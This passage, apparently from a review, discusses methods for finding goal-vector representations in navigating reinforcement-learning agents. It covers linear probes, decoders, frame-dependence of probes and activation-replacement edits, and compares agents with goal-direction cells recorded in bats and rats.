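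Leaving the point free also guards against a wrong assumption about the agent's goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the cheese-seeking network described earlier. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between them, three distances in the maze layout predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. A search that tested only the bearing of the cheese would miss any units tuned to the corner.

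The nested models have to be built carefully, because an agent's position and its goal's position together determine the goal vector. A model with a separate value for every combination of the two positions can already fit any effect of the vector, so adding the vector can't improve it. Matched pairs give a clearer test. Suppose the agent is at (1, 1) with its goal at (4, 5), as in the first section's example, and later at (2, 0) with its goal at (5, 4). Both positions have changed, but the goal is still 3 m east and 4 m north of the agent. A unit that codes the allocentric vector should respond equally in both cases, and its response should change when the displacement does.

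The models should also include the agent's own outputs. Many agents compute an estimate of future reward and a probability for each action, neither of which researchers can read directly from a bat. Including both would show whether apparent goal tuning actually reflects expected reward or a planned turn.

### Decoding from the whole network

A goal vector may be spread across many units, none of which is clearly tuned to it. A decoder can still find it, but a powerful decoder may compute the vector itself rather than read it from the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, checked for this in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained small linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next move onto it and the direction in which the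 agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's activity did far better than probes on the raw picture of the board, so much of the computation must have happened in the network.

Another check is to train the same decoder on arbitrary labels. If it learns those as well as the goal vector, its success is weak evidence that the network represents the goal vector. Arghal and colleagues used a third check when they decoded the language model's future moves. Their decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. It got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Making the decoder larger didn't reliably help, which suggests that it wasn't solving the maze on its own.

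The theta sweeps are a reason to decode the goal at every time step. A goal signal that appears briefly, perhaps only as the agent sets off, would almost vanish in an average over the whole trip. The Sokoban agent runs its recurrent network three times before each move, so researchers should decode after each run, not only after the move. They should also decode from each layer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports on a network trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid, without labels for the subgoals. Linear probes identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onward.

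A decoder also has to work for goals it wasn't fitted on. If there are only five goals, it can learn a separate rule for each and do well even if the network doesn't represent any vector. Fitting the decoder on 80% of the goal locations and testing it on the rest would show whether this had happened. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng used such a split to test their agents' behaviour, but not a decoder.

### Why the frame of the probe matters

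A linear probe computes a weighted sum of unit activities, with fixed weights. Suppose some units linearly encode the agent's position p and others linearly encode the goal's position g. The probe can then compute the allocentric goal vector, g − p, by reading both positions and subtracting. Its success shows that the network contains both positions, but the network itself may never subtract one from the other.

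The egocentric vector is different, because it also requires a rotation by the heading θ. If the goal is x metres east and y metres north of the agent, and θ is measured counterclockwise from east, then

distance ahead = x cos θ + y sin θ

distance to the left = −x sin θ + y cos θ

For a goal 3 m east and 4 m north, this gives:

| Heading | Ahead | To the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (east) | 3 | 4 |
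| 90° (north) | 4 | −3 |
| 180° (west) | −3 | −4 |
| 270° (south) | −4 | 3 |

Each column adds up to zero. A probe given only the two positions must produce the same output at all four headings, and the best such output is zero. A probe given only the heading has the same problem if the goal is equally often on every side of the agent. Combining the two kinds of unit in a linear probe doesn't help, because the formulas multiply position by heading and the probe can only add them.

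This can be proved for any code, not just a linear one. Suppose headings are uniform and independent of the positions, and the average displacement is zero. Let f be the activity of any unit that depends only on the positions, and h the activity of any unit that depends only on heading. With E for the average over all states, the covariances with the distance ahead are

E[f x] E[cos θ] + E[f y] E[sin θ] = 0

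E[x] E[h cos θ] + E[y] E[h sin θ] = 0

The first is zero because cos θ and sin θ average to zero over the circle, and the second is zero because x and y average to zero. The same reasoning applies to the distance to the left. A linear probe on units like these therefore explains none of the variation in the egocentric vector, even though the network contains all the information needed to calculate it.

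Unbalanced sampling can hide this. If the average displacement isn't zero, heading alone explains a share of the variation equal to the squared length of the average displacement divided by the average squared distance. With an average displacement of (3, 4) m and an average squared distance of 50 m², that share is 25/50, or half. An agent that nearly always faces its goal causes a similar problem, because the distance ahead almost equals the distance to the goal.

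In ForageWorld, Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode allocentric but not egocentric positions, and they took this as evidence about which frame the agent uses. But their decoders were linear, so the same result could come from a network that encodes position and heading separately and combines them only when it chooses an action. The proof's conditions hold only roughly in ForageWorld, because an agent tends to move the way it faces.

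In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, the decoder for the city agent's goal direction had a hidden layer of 128 units, so it could do the multiplication itself. The limits of a linear probe therefore can't explain its error of about 60 degrees. But even an accurate decoder would have shown only that the agent held the information needed to compute the goal direction, not that the agent had computed it.

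The linear probe may also have scored low on the language model's map because of how it was designed. Arghal and colleagues' probe had to predict what was on a square from the network's activity and the square's coordinates. To do this, a probe has to check whether the coordinates match the goal's position. A linear probe can't make this comparison directly, so it could do badly even if the network encoded the goal's row and column linearly.

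Recovering the egocentric vector with a linear probe and balanced sampling is good evidence that some units combine heading with position. But those units might only code particular combinations of place and heading, which would be enough for the probe to succeed if the goal never moved. Ruling this out requires a test with new goals.

### Changing the goal and watching the agent

Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze and looked at the network's most likely move at the point where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% figure is the control, since it measures the effect of swapping activity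 without moving the cheese.

Raising a single activation out of 32,768 could also redirect the network, though not to every location. Moving the real cheese still worked better than changing all 11 channels, so the network must have tracked the cheese in other ways. Because networks can have this kind of redundancy, a failed edit is weak evidence that a network doesn't use the edited representation.

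For a goal vector, the edit should change only the decoded direction. Allchin compared edits along the decoded direction with edits of equal size in a random direction, which shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. The edited activity should also stay within the range that occurs naturally. Otherwise, the agent may change course just because its network is in a state it has never been in.

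The agent's path after an edit could also help researchers identify what they changed, although the following predictions are untested. If they change a stored goal location once, the agent should go to the new location and search there. If they change the goal bearing once, in a network that recalculates it at every step, the agent should turn and then correct itself. If they rotate the bearing 30 degrees to the left at every step, an agent in open space should spiral into the goal, covering about 5.8 m to reach a goal 5 m away.

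We can learn more by replacing a representation than by scrambling it. Like Jin and Jia's agent, the one in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) settled on a solution much sooner when it was given a hidden state that already contained one. Randomizing the dimensions that a correlation analysis had identified removed this advantage. The agent therefore needs those dimensions, but they could hold a route, a map or a goal. Replacing their values with those from a different goal would help show which of these they hold.

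### What the animal recordings warn against

Convergence sinks may be a by-product of theta sweeps, and single units in a recurrent network could acquire goal tuning in a similar way. If recent activity makes a unit less responsive, its tuning will depend on which way the agent has been turning. Researchers can easily check this by bringing the agent to the same position and heading through a left turn and through a right turn, then comparing the unit's preferred bearing.

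A goal signal can also be small. In Golipour and colleagues' recordings, the goal axis accounted for about 5% of the variance in CA1 activity. A plot of the two or three largest principal components of an agent's activity could easily leave out a signal this small, so researchers should use goal labels to look for it, as demixed principal component analysis does.

Finally, a network may contain a variable without using it. Rats reached an unmarked goal even though their postrhinal cells followed a misplaced card. In the language model, copying one layer never changed the move. But copying all the layers did change it where it should have, so the information may be spread over several layers rather than unused. Arghal and colleagues also copied activity between maps that called for the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 tests, which shows that copying doesn't simply disrupt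 the model.

### Where the analogy fails

An agent's designer chooses which movements it can make, and this choice affects what the network learns. When Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents had to reach the fixed goal using only turns and forward steps, no place-like units appeared. When they approached the cylinder by moving only north, south, east or west, far fewer egocentric units appeared. Bats have to turn their bodies, so finding no bearing units in an agent that moves only in compass directions would tell us little about them.

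Designers can also choose the coordinate frame of the input. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* (2026) compares drone agents that received the same map in different coordinates. In one comparison, allocentric coordinates raised the success rate by 4.41 percentage points over egocentric ones, but by only 2.08 points when the system held the drone's target fixed during flight. An agent can also use both frames. The agent in *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* chooses its moves by summing an egocentric value map and an allocentric one.

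The number of tuned units also depends on training settings, not just on the agent's task, because these settings influence whether a network spreads a variable across all its units. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng switched off a random share of units during training, a method called dropout. Raising that share to 50% increased the number of place-like units in the task with the fixed goal. Comparing the percentage of tuned units in an agent with the 19% of goal-direction cells in bats would therefore mean little.

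An agent may also pursue a goal without computing a vector to it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that heads for places whose learned representation resembles the goal's, even when a shorter path leads directly to the goal. This is close to the simple method of matching place-cell patterns. The Sokoban agent represents its plans as directions attached to individual squares. By changing those directions, Bush, Chung and colleagues could make it form and carry out a different plan. In such an agent, researchers would do better to look for a direction at each place, as in the model of convergence sinks that bend around walls.
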